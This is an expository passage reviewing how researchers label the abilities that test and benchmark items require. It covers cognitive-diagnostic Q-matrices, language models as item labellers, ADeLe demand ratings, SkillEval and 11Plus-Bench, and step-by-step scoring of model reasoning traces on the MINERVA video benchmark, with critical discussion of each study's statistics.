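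The direct method could have an unfair advantage, since researchers have published these items and their Q-matrix many times and a model may have memorized them. To check, Zhang, Jin and Xue changed the numbers in the items. The direct matrices still mostly matched, but memorization could explain Haiku's results at low temperatures.

### When the expert matrix may be wrong

Agreement with experts is a good test only if the experts are right. Zhang, Jin and Xue also used the DINA model to fit the matrices to the answers of 536 examinees. DeepSeek's matrix from labelled steps fitted the answers as well as the expert matrix did (5,044.9 against 5,045.8 on a measure where lower is better), even though eight of its 44 entries differed. GPT-4o mini's direct matrix overlapped with the expert matrix nearly as much, but its fit was 347 points worse. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to fit, because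 it matters which entries differ.

Two matrices that fit equally well can still lead to different conclusions about examinees. Under the more general G-DINA model, only 64% of examinees had the same estimated set of abilities with DeepSeek's matrix as with the expert one. Neither the expert matrix nor any of the 2,000 matrices met Gu and Xu's conditions for telling the abilities apart.

Two standard statistical checks suggested removing three 1s from the expert matrix. Two of these were "simplifying" entries that most of the models' matrices lacked, so the models may have been right about them. But in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), experts rejected most of the changes suggested by a similar check. It flagged 104 of 754 expert codings for three physics tests, and the experts agreed to change 20.

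In the thermodynamics study, some of the models' matrices predicted students' answers better than the expert matrix did. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a correct answer receives a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one. GPT-5's best matrix reached 0.780 and the expert matrix 0.717. GPT-5's matrix was the best of dozens of candidates, so luck may account for part of the difference. A label can also improve prediction without naming the right misconception. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat better fit as one source of support and still want experts to review the labels.

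### Models as labellers of reading and mathematics items

Hwang and colleagues compared eight models with their three experts on reading items. They scored each with macro F1, which balances missed labels against false ones, gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 100:

| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the passage a reader needs (3 categories) | 74.8 (GPT-4o) | 87.0 |
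| How far the wording differs (3 levels) | 82.0 (Mistral-24B) | 84.9 |
| How far the wording differs (5 levels) | 61.3 (GPT-4o) | 83.0 |

Labels on the five-level scale also depend on whether the words appear in a different order, which the models often overlooked. For instance, GPT-4o's output described "The diamonds were bought from Africa" as having the same word order as "She bought a bag of diamonds from Africa".

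The experts' scores are probably too high. Hwang and colleagues discarded every item on which all three experts disagreed and based the final labels on the experts' judgments, so each expert was scored partly against their own. Most of the models date from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but Zhang, Jin and Xue note that when Fan and colleagues had models label the Michigan reading test, newer versions agreed less with Li and Suen's matrix.

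Models can also help to decide which labels people should check. Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BloomEval*, labelled tens of thousands of mathematics problems by the level of thinking required, using the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Three language models labelled each problem. Experts then reviewed samples of the results:

| Agreement between the three models | How the label was settled | Labels that experts corrected |
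|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Accept the label | Under 1.5% |
| Two agree | Accept the majority label | 7.2% |
| None agree | A stronger model labels again, then an expert decides | 33.4% |

This division of work is sensible because the experts' time goes to the problems where the models are least reliable. In one problem, the solver has to prove that a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) is at least 3/2. The three models chose "apply", "analyse" and "evaluate". An expert settled on "analyse" because the main difficulty is seeing the structure of the expression and choosing a suitable inequality.

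The low correction rate for unanimous labels may overstate their accuracy, because the experts were reviewing existing labels. Beck and colleagues found with emissions data that reviewers tend to accept a suggestion when rejecting it means supplying a replacement. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In the Thai study, the three language models agreed with one another more than the three human examiners did (average kappa of 0.71 against 0.47), but this doesn't show that the models were better examiners.

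Duan and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.81 between the models and the experts, but not how well the experts agreed with each other before seeing any labels. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, reports the two kinds of agreement separately and treats agreement between humans as the upper limit on reliability. A model can exceed that limit if researchers compare it with a consensus of several people, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Readers still need the human figure to interpret the model's, since a kappa of 0.81 would mean something different if two experts reached only 0.6 with each other.

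### Whether steps make the labels more reliable

Reasoning-Trace Analysis suggests that, for most models, writing out reasoning steps makes labels less stable and moves them further from the experts'. The results for reading items are more mixed. With no examples in the prompt, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on judging how much of the passage a reader needs from 58.5 to 71.1. The same request lowered Gemma2-9B's score on the three-level wording task from 60.4 to 52.9. Qwen3-32B did worse on both tasks with its extended "thinking" mode on.

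In BloomEval, Grok-3 identified the right level for 48% of problems from the question alone and for 58% when it could also see solution steps. But Duan and colleagues built those steps to climb through the levels, starting at "remember" and stopping at the problem's own level. They removed the level names, but a model could still infer a lot about the level from the number of steps or from the verbs, which they had chosen from a fixed list for each level, such as "recall" for "remember" and "verify" for "evaluate". When they removed this list from the prompt Grok-3 used to label its own steps, its kappa with the reference fell from 0.81 to 0.42. The list improves agreement, but some of that agreement is only about which verb belongs to which level.

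Reasoning steps make labels much easier to inspect. One reading item asks whether a character called Sadness wanted to stay alone. One sentence establishes that Sadness is being spoken to, and the next gives her reply that she needs to be by herself. GPT-4o cited both sentences in its steps but labelled the item as needing only one. The label alone would have looked like a difference of opinion, but with the steps a reviewer can see the mistake in a few seconds. The steps also let Zhang, Jin and Xue trace missing labels to a rule in their own prompt, which they could not have done from a table of 1s and 0s.

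On this evidence, steps make labels easier to correct but not more reliable. Human chains might do better, because annotators who label the same chain start from the same solution, but none of these studies tested this. A test would give one group of annotators the items alone and another group the items with a human chain, then compare the kappas. The second group should agree more, but if everyone sees the same chain, some of the improvement will come from not showing them other ways to solve the item. Each item would therefore need chains from several solvers, with at least two annotators labelling every chain.

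## Testing the labels against the scores of people and AI systems

Annotators can all agree on a label that has nothing to do with why people or AI systems get an item wrong. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the labels predict scores. If a puzzle requires mental folding, a person or AI system that has failed other folding puzzles should be more likely to fail this one.

Researchers should test the prediction on items they did not use to fit it, because a flexible statistical model can reproduce old answers without finding a pattern that applies to new items. A common measure of success, used in the thermodynamics study, is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Suppose half of a benchmark's items have the label "folding", and a system gets 40% of those and 80% of the others right. Predicting its answers from the label alone gives an AUC of 0.71.

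That result could just mean that folding puzzles are hard for everyone. A label that names an ability should also distinguish solvers who are strong in that ability from those who are weak in it. If one system is weak at folding and another at counting, they should fail different items even when their total scores are the same.

### Step counts in 11Plus-Bench

*11PLUS-BENCH* (2025) comes closest to testing labels from human chains in this way. It contains 915 spatial puzzles at the level of the 11-plus, a school entrance test. Of these, 824 come from the web and 91 from commercial test providers. Nearly half the puzzles involve folding either paper with holes punched in it or flat shapes that form cubes.

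Three annotators with postgraduate training in mathematics or engineering answered each puzzle. For most of the puzzles, they also broke their reasoning into steps and put every step into one of four categories. A chain for a paper-folding puzzle might look like this:

| Step | Category |
|---|---|
| Work out which way the paper folds | Spatial relation analysis |
| Unfold it and mirror the hole | Spatial manipulation |
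| Find the option with the same pattern | Pattern matching |

The other category, logical deduction, covers steps such as inferring that two faces of a cube can't be next to each other. A puzzle's labels are the numbers of steps in each category, here 1, 1, 1 and 0. The annotators also measured visual complexity by counting the lines, faces or symbols in each puzzle and its answer options.

The annotators' step counts correlated at about 0.8 or higher, and their visual counts matched exactly. The annotators did not have to record full steps for the most standardised tasks, such as rotating a flat shape. The developers' three examples of such tasks cover 186 of the 915 puzzles, and step counts can't explain why one of those 186 puzzles is harder than another.

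Three other people then attempted 402 of the puzzles. The developers trained a classifier to predict which puzzles each person answered correctly from seven features: the four step counts, the visual complexity of the question and of the options, and the image resolution. They divided the puzzles into five parts and predicted the results for each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

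| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Classifier's weighted F1 | 0.631 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| Weighted F1 from always predicting "correct" | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's AUC | 0.579 | 0.643 | 0.621 |

The developers call these people's correctness "highly predictable", but the table doesn't support this. Unlike macro F1, weighted F1 gives more weight to the more common outcome, so it is high for anyone who is usually right. The third row, calculated from the published accuracies, shows that a rule that uses no information about the puzzle scores almost as high. The AUC doesn't have this problem. It ranges from 0.58 to 0.64, which is better than chance but lower than the 0.71 from a single label in the invented example.

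The step counts also contributed less to predicting errors than visual complexity did. The complexity of the answer options was the strongest predictor, followed by the number of spatial manipulation steps. The step counts were much better at explaining response times. People took longer on questions with more steps of spatial relation analysis, spatial manipulation or logical deduction, while visual complexity made little difference. They answered faster when questions involved more pattern matching, perhaps because they could eliminate some options at a glance.

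One explanation is that people made most of their mistakes in seeing the patterns, a step that a chain tends to leave out. An annotator writes "find the option with the same pattern" whether the options have three lines or thirty. Mistakes are also harder to predict statistically. Every puzzle has a response time, but all three people answered 241 of the 402 puzzles correctly, which left few mistakes to learn from. For the predicted times, the developers report an average error of under a second, but the spread of about four seconds is a better guide to accuracy because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a linear regression's average error.

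The same features mostly failed to predict which puzzles 14 AI models would get right. The developers conclude that the models lack the internal structure for reliable spatial reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models were often guessing. The open models did no better than chance, and OpenAI's o3 got about 39% right when given the question and options as separate images. If a model can solve 10% of five-option puzzles and guesses the rest, it will get 28% right, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers will be luck, which no label can predict. The models tended to do better on puzzles that more of the people solved, so their answers were not entirely random. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models that guess less often would be a fairer test of the labels.

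### Rating the demands directly with ADeLe

Researchers can also label items without recording a chain. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each item's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or more". Their collection, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 text items from 20 benchmarks. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, and five for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it.

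Each level has a written description and three example items. In one well-known puzzle, Anne secretly moves Sally's marble, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Five people also rated a sample of items. Their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. They then settled on consensus ratings. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings with these gave an average of 0.86, which Zhou and colleagues call an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a correlation can be high even when the ratings never match.

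The same scales describe AI systems. A system's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided no other demand on the item is higher. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, 3,785 items met this condition. The model got 62% of them right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay the same. This is an advantage over benchmark scores, which depend on how many hard items the developer included.

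One can predict whether a system will pass an item by comparing the system's abilities with the item's demands. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4. Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by training a separate statistical model for each system, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. On new tasks and benchmarks, these models predicted results better than methods that work from the text of the items, including fine-tuned language models.

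*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of that version, the method was about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would succeed on unfamiliar tasks. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of items right.

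The ratings also differ widely between benchmarks with similar names. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests require different levels of reasoning and knowledge.

ADeLe predicts AI systems' answers much more convincingly than 11Plus-Bench does, but Zhou and colleagues expect an important part of this success to come from its measures of unusualness, length and guessability rather than its ability scales. Some ability scales are also hard to tell apart. Ratings on the learning and abstraction scale correlate at more than 0.8 with ratings on two other scales, so a system that fails items rated high on all three could be weak in any of those abilities.

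### What a chain could add to a rating

A rater who sees only the question has to imagine how someone would solve it. The answer to the GAIA question about acne is a single number from a website, so a rater might give the question low ratings for everything except searching. With the annotator's eight-step log, the rater could judge the demands of the steps someone actually took.

With chains, raters could also rate each route separately. In the fraction problems, for example, a single rating for quantitative reasoning might hide the difference between borrowing and converting.

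Whether giving raters human reasoning chains would improve predictions is an open question, and fairly easy to test. Raters could label the same items twice, first from the questions alone and then with several human chains, and researchers could compare how well each set of ratings predicts success on new items. Collecting the chains would take considerable time, since a person can solve and write up only a few items in the time GPT-4o takes to rate thousands.

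### Fitting Q-matrices to AI results

Two studies from 2026 fit a Q-matrix to the answers of many AI models, but neither takes its labels from human reasoning chains. Both replace the all-or-nothing rule of the DINA model with a neural network in which a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. A language model listed the abilities each item requires and helped organise them into a set of 35 abilities, such as "polynomials" and "error diagnosis". Experts reviewed the whole set. A language model then matched the items to the abilities, and experts checked a random 10% of its labels.

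On held-out items, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 when the researchers estimated abilities on one benchmark and predicted answers on another. They compare this with an AUC of 0.50 from each model's overall accuracy, but that baseline had to score 0.50 because it can't rank one item above another. If a model gets 70% of items right, its overall accuracy predicts a 70% chance of success on every new item.

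The labels therefore contain information about which items are hard, but it is less clear that they distinguish 35 separate abilities. A language model may list more abilities for a problem that looks difficult, or choose "robustness analysis" over "element identification", and the labels would then work as a rough difficulty rating. A prediction based only on the number of labels would be a more demanding baseline.

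Zhang, Gong and colleagues also found that estimates of the same ability usually agreed across benchmarks. For 14 of the 19 abilities with enough items, the correlation was above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. However, a model that is good at mathematics in general will rank high on every ability in every benchmark. If "polynomials" is a separate ability, its estimates in one benchmark should correlate more with its estimates in another than with estimates of, say, probability.

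*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of results, from 3,811 models on 9,523 items in five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini named two to four skills for each question, which produced 13,276 different descriptions. An automatic procedure then grouped similar descriptions into 100 skills. Three people with engineering degrees checked 780 skill-question pairs, and in 83.6% of cases a majority agreed that the question required the skill. They did not look for required skills that the labels had missed.

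Stable names are very useful for comparing models, but they were not necessary for predicting individual answers. On new items, Arda and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.72, compared with about 0.75 for a method whose dimensions have no names and change almost completely each time it is trained. The named skills were much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between training runs. They also gave better estimates of each model's score on every benchmark.

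In a separate test, Arda and colleagues estimated skills for 200 models that they had left out of training. Before seeing any of a model's answers, they assumed it had the average skill profile of the others, and predicted which items it would fail with an AUC of 0.682. After 7,618 answers, the AUC was 0.693. These predictions therefore relied almost entirely on knowing which items are hard for models in general. The answers helped more in predicting whole benchmark scores, reducing the average error from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

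Arda and colleagues also tested whether a model's estimated skill says anything about its accuracy on new items beyond what simpler scores already say. They calculated the correlation that remains after taking those scores into account, and in two cases repeated the calculation after shuffling the skill labels within each benchmark:

| Scores taken into account | Remaining correlation | With shuffled labels |
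|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The labels predict scores better than shuffled labels do, so they contain some information. But once we know how a model did on each subtask, such as a set of puzzles about nested lies, its estimated skills add almost nothing to the prediction. The labels may largely reproduce the task types that the benchmarks' designers had already separated.

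Some individual items do fit their labels. One puzzle about people trading books requires both following a sequence of events and keeping track of objects. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, while models with only one solved it 22% or 33% of the time. An "and" rule predicts this kind of pattern, though this is one selected example.

Arda and colleagues' experiment with solutions is relevant to whether chains would help. For 2,470 mathematics and science items, they had GPT-4o-mini name the skills once from the question alone and once with a reference solution. The wording of the two sets of labels overlapped by 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs from the question alone. Seeing a solution clearly changes the labels, but it's uncertain whether it improves them. When another language model was asked which set was better, it chose each about equally often. A better test would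 have compared how well each set predicts answers.

### Two checks without labelled items

Two other studies examined what whole benchmarks measure without labelling their items. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of a model to see which benchmark scores would fall. They defined ten abilities and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw samples of these questions picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

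For each ability, the researchers worked out which of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) mattered most for those questions. They then set about 1% of the weights in certain layers to zero and ran the benchmarks again. The impact of an ability is the share of the model's score above chance that is lost:

impact = (original score − score after disabling) / (original score − chance score)

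An impact of 1 means the score falls to chance, and an impact of 0 means it doesn't change. By this measure, GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding relationships between things, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes.

These findings would be striking if the disabled weights really corresponded to the abilities. Kim and colleagues' own figures for Llama-3.1-8B give some reason for doubt. NQ-Open consists of factual questions, and the chance score is zero on both benchmarks, so the impact is simply the share of the score that is lost:

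| Weights disabled | GSM8K score | Impact | NQ-Open score | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | | 17.9% | |
| Contextual recall | 73.5% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.24 |

Disabling the "quantitative" weights lowered scores on factual questions by a far larger proportion than scores on mathematics. Perhaps those weights serve several functions, or any damage easily disrupts the model's recall of facts. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights would help distinguish these explanations. The profiles also differed somewhat between the three models tested, all small, so they depend partly on the model and not just on the benchmark.

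*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or little variation, and tested whether the remaining rankings agree as the benchmarks' names imply. If the names are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

Except for summarisation, rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. The study also tested whether estimating a separate ability for each of two benchmarks predicted answers better than estimating a single ability for both. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 on average for two reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

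Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-text answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. The label of one benchmark, BBQ, seems to be wrong. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, and it includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

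However, a correlation between two benchmarks can't show that they require the same abilities. In a school with pupils of all ages, spelling and arithmetic scores will correlate strongly because older pupils are better at both. Similarly, larger and newer AI models tend to be better at most things, and the study did not remove the effect of this general ability. Although a system could still have reasoning without knowledge or knowledge without reasoning, the results show that current scores do little to distinguish the two, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads the scores as separate measurements.

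Benchmark Profiling has the advantage of changing a model's weights directly, while the correlation study covers many more models and doesn't depend on finding the right weights. Neither can replace item labels, because a benchmark's average reveals little about any particular item. If half of the items in a reasoning benchmark required only recall, both methods would show a mixture of reasoning and recall without identifying which items required only recall.

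### Why a label that predicts well can have the wrong name

A statistical model uses only the 1s and 0s in a Q-matrix, not the column names, so renaming the "borrowing" column "courage" would not change any prediction. The scores can support the claim that a group of items belongs together, but they can't show that the group's name is right.

SkillEval has a good example. One of its skills is called "Quadratic Formula", and two of the items that Arda and colleagues use to illustrate it are:

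- Find the domain of f(x) = √(√(x² − 16) − 3).
- If −6 ≤ a ≤ −2 and 3 ≤ b ≤ 5, find the greatest value of (a + b)/a.

Neither problem requires the quadratic formula. The first reduces to x² ≥ 25, and the second to making b/a as close to zero as possible. The skill they share is more likely to be algebraic manipulation. The people who checked SkillEval's labels saw revised names, which may have been more accurate, but revising the names would not have changed the predictions.

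Even when a label accurately describes some of the steps, another feature of the problems may explain why it predicts scores. In 11Plus-Bench, puzzles with more manipulation steps might also have more complicated drawings. In mathematics benchmarks, problems that require a proof might also be longer or less common in training data. Researchers can include such features in the prediction, as Zhou and colleagues did, but only if they have thought of them.

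A more convincing test changes one demand and keeps the rest of the item as similar as possible. For example, by the usual method, 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 and 4 10/12 − 2 7/12 both require subtracting fractions, separating whole numbers and simplifying, but only the first requires borrowing. If the borrowing label is right, people who can't borrow should often solve the second problem and fail the first, and should rarely do the reverse. People who convert to improper fractions should find the two about equally hard. Researchers therefore need to know which method each person used, which they can learn by recording the person's reasoning chain for both problems.

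## Finding the step at which an AI system fails

Even accurate labels show only which abilities an item requires, not which of them a system failed to apply on a particular attempt. To find out, researchers can compare the system's trace with a human reasoning chain step by step, or give the system the result of one human step and see whether it can then finish the item.

### Scoring the trace and supplying a step

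One question in *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025), the video benchmark with the hockey question, asks roughly how long a woman would take to knead some dough if she worked twice as fast. The options are 20, 30 and 45 seconds, 2 minutes and 3 minutes. The human chain comes down to three steps:

1. Find when she works the dough, which is from 01:11 to 02:40.
2. Subtract to get 89 seconds.
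3. Halve this to get about 45 seconds.

Suppose two models get the question wrong. Model A writes that she works the dough from 01:11 to 01:51, halves the 40 seconds and chooses 20 seconds. Model B writes that it can't find any kneading, and guesses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace compared with the human chain | Step 1 is wrong, but steps 2 and 3 follow correctly from it | Step 1 is wrong, and there are no further steps to score |
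| Answer after a hint that she works from 01:11 to 02:40 | 45 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Answer after a hint that she takes 89 seconds | 45 seconds | 3 minutes |

Model A's trace suggests that its only difficulty was finding the right part of the video, and the hints confirm this. Model B has a second problem, which is that it doubles the time instead of halving it. Its trace couldn't show this because the model never reached that step.

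MINERVA's labels for this question include counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about "what if" cases). If most models that fail can answer when given the times the kneading starts and stops, then their difficulty is in searching the video, and their failures are not evidence of weak counterfactual reasoning.

A correct answer after a hint can also be luck, since a guess has a one in five chance of being right and models often answer differently when asked twice. Researchers should therefore ask the model again without a hint and compare the results.

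### Sub-questions about photographs

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar et al., 2020) checked intermediate steps before it was common for models to write them out. The task was visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph. For questions that require background knowledge, such as whether the bananas are ripe enough to eat, crowdworkers wrote 238,000 simpler sub-questions about what is visible, such as whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow.

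The researchers then asked Pythia, a leading model of 2018, both kinds of question:

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| Main question wrong | 17.4% | 12.8% |

When Pythia got the main question right, it got the sub-question wrong 28% of the time. A model that labels the bananas both ripe and green probably didn't judge their ripeness by colour. It may have guessed, relied on black spots, or misinterpreted the sub-question. The 17.4% are easier to interpret, because the model identified the bananas as yellow but still failed to conclude that they were ripe.

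That interpretation assumes that the sub-questions contain enough information to answer the main question. To check this, Selvaraju and colleagues gave people the sub-questions and their answers but not the photograph. For 89.3% of the main questions, at least two out of three people could then answer, compared with 52% when they had neither the photograph nor the sub-questions. The researchers did not check whether the sub-questions were necessary, because that would have required people to think of every possible way to answer the main question.

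Training Pythia on the sub-questions made its answers more consistent. Among the main questions it answered correctly, the share with a correct sub-answer rose from 72% to 77%. But its accuracy on the main questions hardly changed (69.6% to 69.9%), so the model may not have been using its better perception to answer them. Sub-questions show whether a model can perform a step when asked, but not whether it performs that step while answering the main question.

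### MINERVA's scores by skill

MINERVA has 1,515 multiple-choice questions about 223 YouTube videos, including short films, sports, board games, lectures and cooking. The videos last from under two minutes to more than an hour and a half. Raters wrote the questions, options and reasoning chains by hand, much as they later did for Minerva-Ego, and each question had to require at least two of 13 skills. The chains average 92 words and four timestamps. Under the guidelines, every step had to be necessary for a person to get the answer.

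Language models that saw only the questions and options scored between 19% and 23%, which is close to chance. The best reached 29% when given a transcript of the speech. The questions therefore usually require watching the video.

In 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.2%, while people scored 92.5%. The top score has since risen to 78.8%, which *VLX-VR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports for a model trained to search a video repeatedly and store what it finds. The paper lists ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro at 70.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 68.6%.

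| Skill | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | VLX-VR (2026) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 51.7% | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 55.5% | 74.2% | 88.1% |
| State changes | 59.0% | 69.2% | 88.5% |
| Numerical reasoning | 59.4% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| Temporal reasoning | 61.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Situational awareness | 62.7% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Event occurrence | 62.7% | 82.8% | 93.7% |
| Spatial perception | 63.4% | 73.5% | 94.9% |
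| Object recognition | 65.4% | 82.0% | 91.0% |
| Listening | 67.5% | 75.2% | 92.0% |
| Cause and effect | 69.6% | 72.7% | 93.5% |
| Reading | 71.0% | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Goal reasoning | 77.5% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

Counting is the hardest skill for both models and for people. VLX-VR scores nearly as well as people on numerical reasoning and reading, but not on cause and effect. Small differences between the two models mean little, because Li and colleagues seem to have grouped the questions differently. The 2025 percentages for state changes imply 61 questions, and a score of 69.2% is impossible with 61 questions.

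The table also can't show which step went wrong. Every question contributes to the scores for at least two skills, so a model that counts well but looks at the wrong part of the video will get a low score for counting.

### People's scores for 400 traces

To examine the steps themselves, Nagrani and colleagues read model traces and sorted the errors into four types, which became a scoring rubric. The examples are errors by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model:

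| Criterion | What the rater judges | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal grounding | Whether the trace gives an accurate time for each piece of evidence | Placing a wrestling announcement at 03:04 instead of 02:15, and so missing the crowd's boos |
| Perceptual correctness | Whether the model identified objects, events, text and speech correctly | Reading a basketball score as 60–60 instead of 62–60 |
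| Logical reasoning | Whether the conclusions follow from what the model perceived, rightly or wrongly | Concluding that a man in a cage is called Ryan because another character uses that name |
| Completeness | Whether any steps are missing | Giving 49 as the sum of the numbers around two board-game settlements, with no working (the answer is 47) |

Raters used the rubric to score 400 traces, two for each of 200 questions, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. They gave 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the raters had the human chain, they didn't need to watch the whole video for every trace. Gemini 2.0 Pro then scored the same traces with and without the human chain. The correlations (r) show how closely its scores followed people's:

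| Criterion | People's average | Model judge without the chain | Model judge with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal grounding | 0.44 | 0.71 (r = 0.56) | 0.43 (r = 0.79) |
| Perceptual correctness | 0.63 | 0.68 (r = 0.45) | 0.48 (r = 0.59) |
| Completeness | 0.73 | 0.87 (r = 0.07) | 0.75 (r = 0.24) |
| Logical reasoning | 0.77 | 0.92 (r = 0.21) | 0.85 (r = 0.17) |

The human chain seems to help most with timing, which makes sense because a judge can compare two timestamps without understanding the video. Some of the improvement may come from worked examples, which the judge received only when it also received the chain.

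People gave the traces their lowest scores for timing, and Nagrani and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly at locating the right moment. The rubric probably exaggerates this, because a trace loses marks if it leaves out the times, even if the model looked in the right place. InternVideo2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both answered about 35% of the questions correctly, but the model judge gave InternVideo2.5, which tends to write shorter traces with less evidence, 0.16 for timing and Qwen2.5-VL 0.39. Including the rubric in the prompt also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average trace score from 0.65 to 0.75, while its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.5%.

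The judge's logic scores are nearly useless for ranking traces, since their correlation of 0.17 with people's scores accounts for only 3% of the variation in those scores. The correlation is low partly because most traces scored well, which left little variation to predict. A human chain also can't show whether a different argument is sound.

The judge's instructions may not help either. The version that Nagrani and colleagues reprint for Minerva-Ego includes a sample trace for the hockey question. The trace describes two passes and a shot, then gives the correct answer of three passes without mentioning that the shot was actually a pass. It still gets full marks for logic in the sample grade.

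Some correct answers in MINERVA come from poor reasoning. One question asks for the total of all the numbers visible on an electrical connector, the Wago 221. The human chain lists 221, 24, 12, 0.14, 0.2, 4, 5, 50 and 32, which add up to 348.34. One model found the connector mentioned in the transcript but no numbers, so it assumed some digits that such connectors usually carry and added them to get 8. It then chose 348.34 as the closest option, reasoning that other small digits might make up the difference. This counts as a success in the accuracy score, but comparing the trace with the human chain shows that the model never read the numbers on the connector.

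### Hints about where and when to look

In Minerva-Ego, the kitchen benchmark, the model judge gave its lowest scores for perception rather than timing. The models' traces mentioned only 20% to 50% of the relevant objects in the human chains. Nagrani and colleagues therefore tested whether showing models what to look at would improve their performance.

They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 256 frames from each video. For a "where" hint, they circled the objects that the human chain refers to, wrote the objects' names on the frames, or did both. For a "when" hint, they chose frames in which those objects appear, and used evenly spaced frames only to fill any remaining places.

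| Marks on the frames | Evenly spread frames | Frames with the relevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| Circles | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Names | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| Circles and names | 47.3% | 50.3% |

The two kinds of hint help by about the same amount, and together they add 5.8 percentage points. In one question, the model had to identify the first item, other than the eggs, that the user touches with the left hand after rinsing some eggs. Without hints, the model missed one of the two eggs at 03:11, looked too late in the video and chose the handle of a pan at 04:12. With hints, it detected both eggs and found the right answer, an egg carton at 03:42. A rater who saw only the first trace might have recorded a timing error, although a perception error caused it.

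These hints are less precise than the result of a single human step. The researchers could link only 82% of the objects in the chains to outlines in the video, and they chose frames in which the objects appear instead of using the chain's timestamps. The names can also reveal part of the answer. In another question, the user touches a spoon, a pan and a knob, and the model has to name the third object. The chain mentions all three but not the other two options, a knife and a spatula, so a model could rule those out just by reading the labels.

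The "when" hint also gives the model more frames from the relevant moments, so the improvement may not come from better searching. With 512 evenly spread frames and no hints, Gemini scored 49.1%, almost as much as with 256 frames and both hints. Even with both hints, it scored more than 40 points below people. Either the hints left out much of what the models needed, or most of the difficulty comes after they find the right objects.

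When the researchers had Gemini name the objects to look for and a separate detector find them, the best result was 47.0%. This version doesn't need a human reasoning chain, so it could also work on new questions.

Choosing what to watch seems to matter more in longer videos. In *SAVE*, Wilk, Prokudin and Wang (2026) let Gemini 3 Flash choose which parts of each MINERVA video to inspect. It scored 66.4%, about the same as the 64.8% it scored when processing the videos directly, at 60% lower cost. Its advantage over a direct method that used the same amount of data grew with the length of the video.

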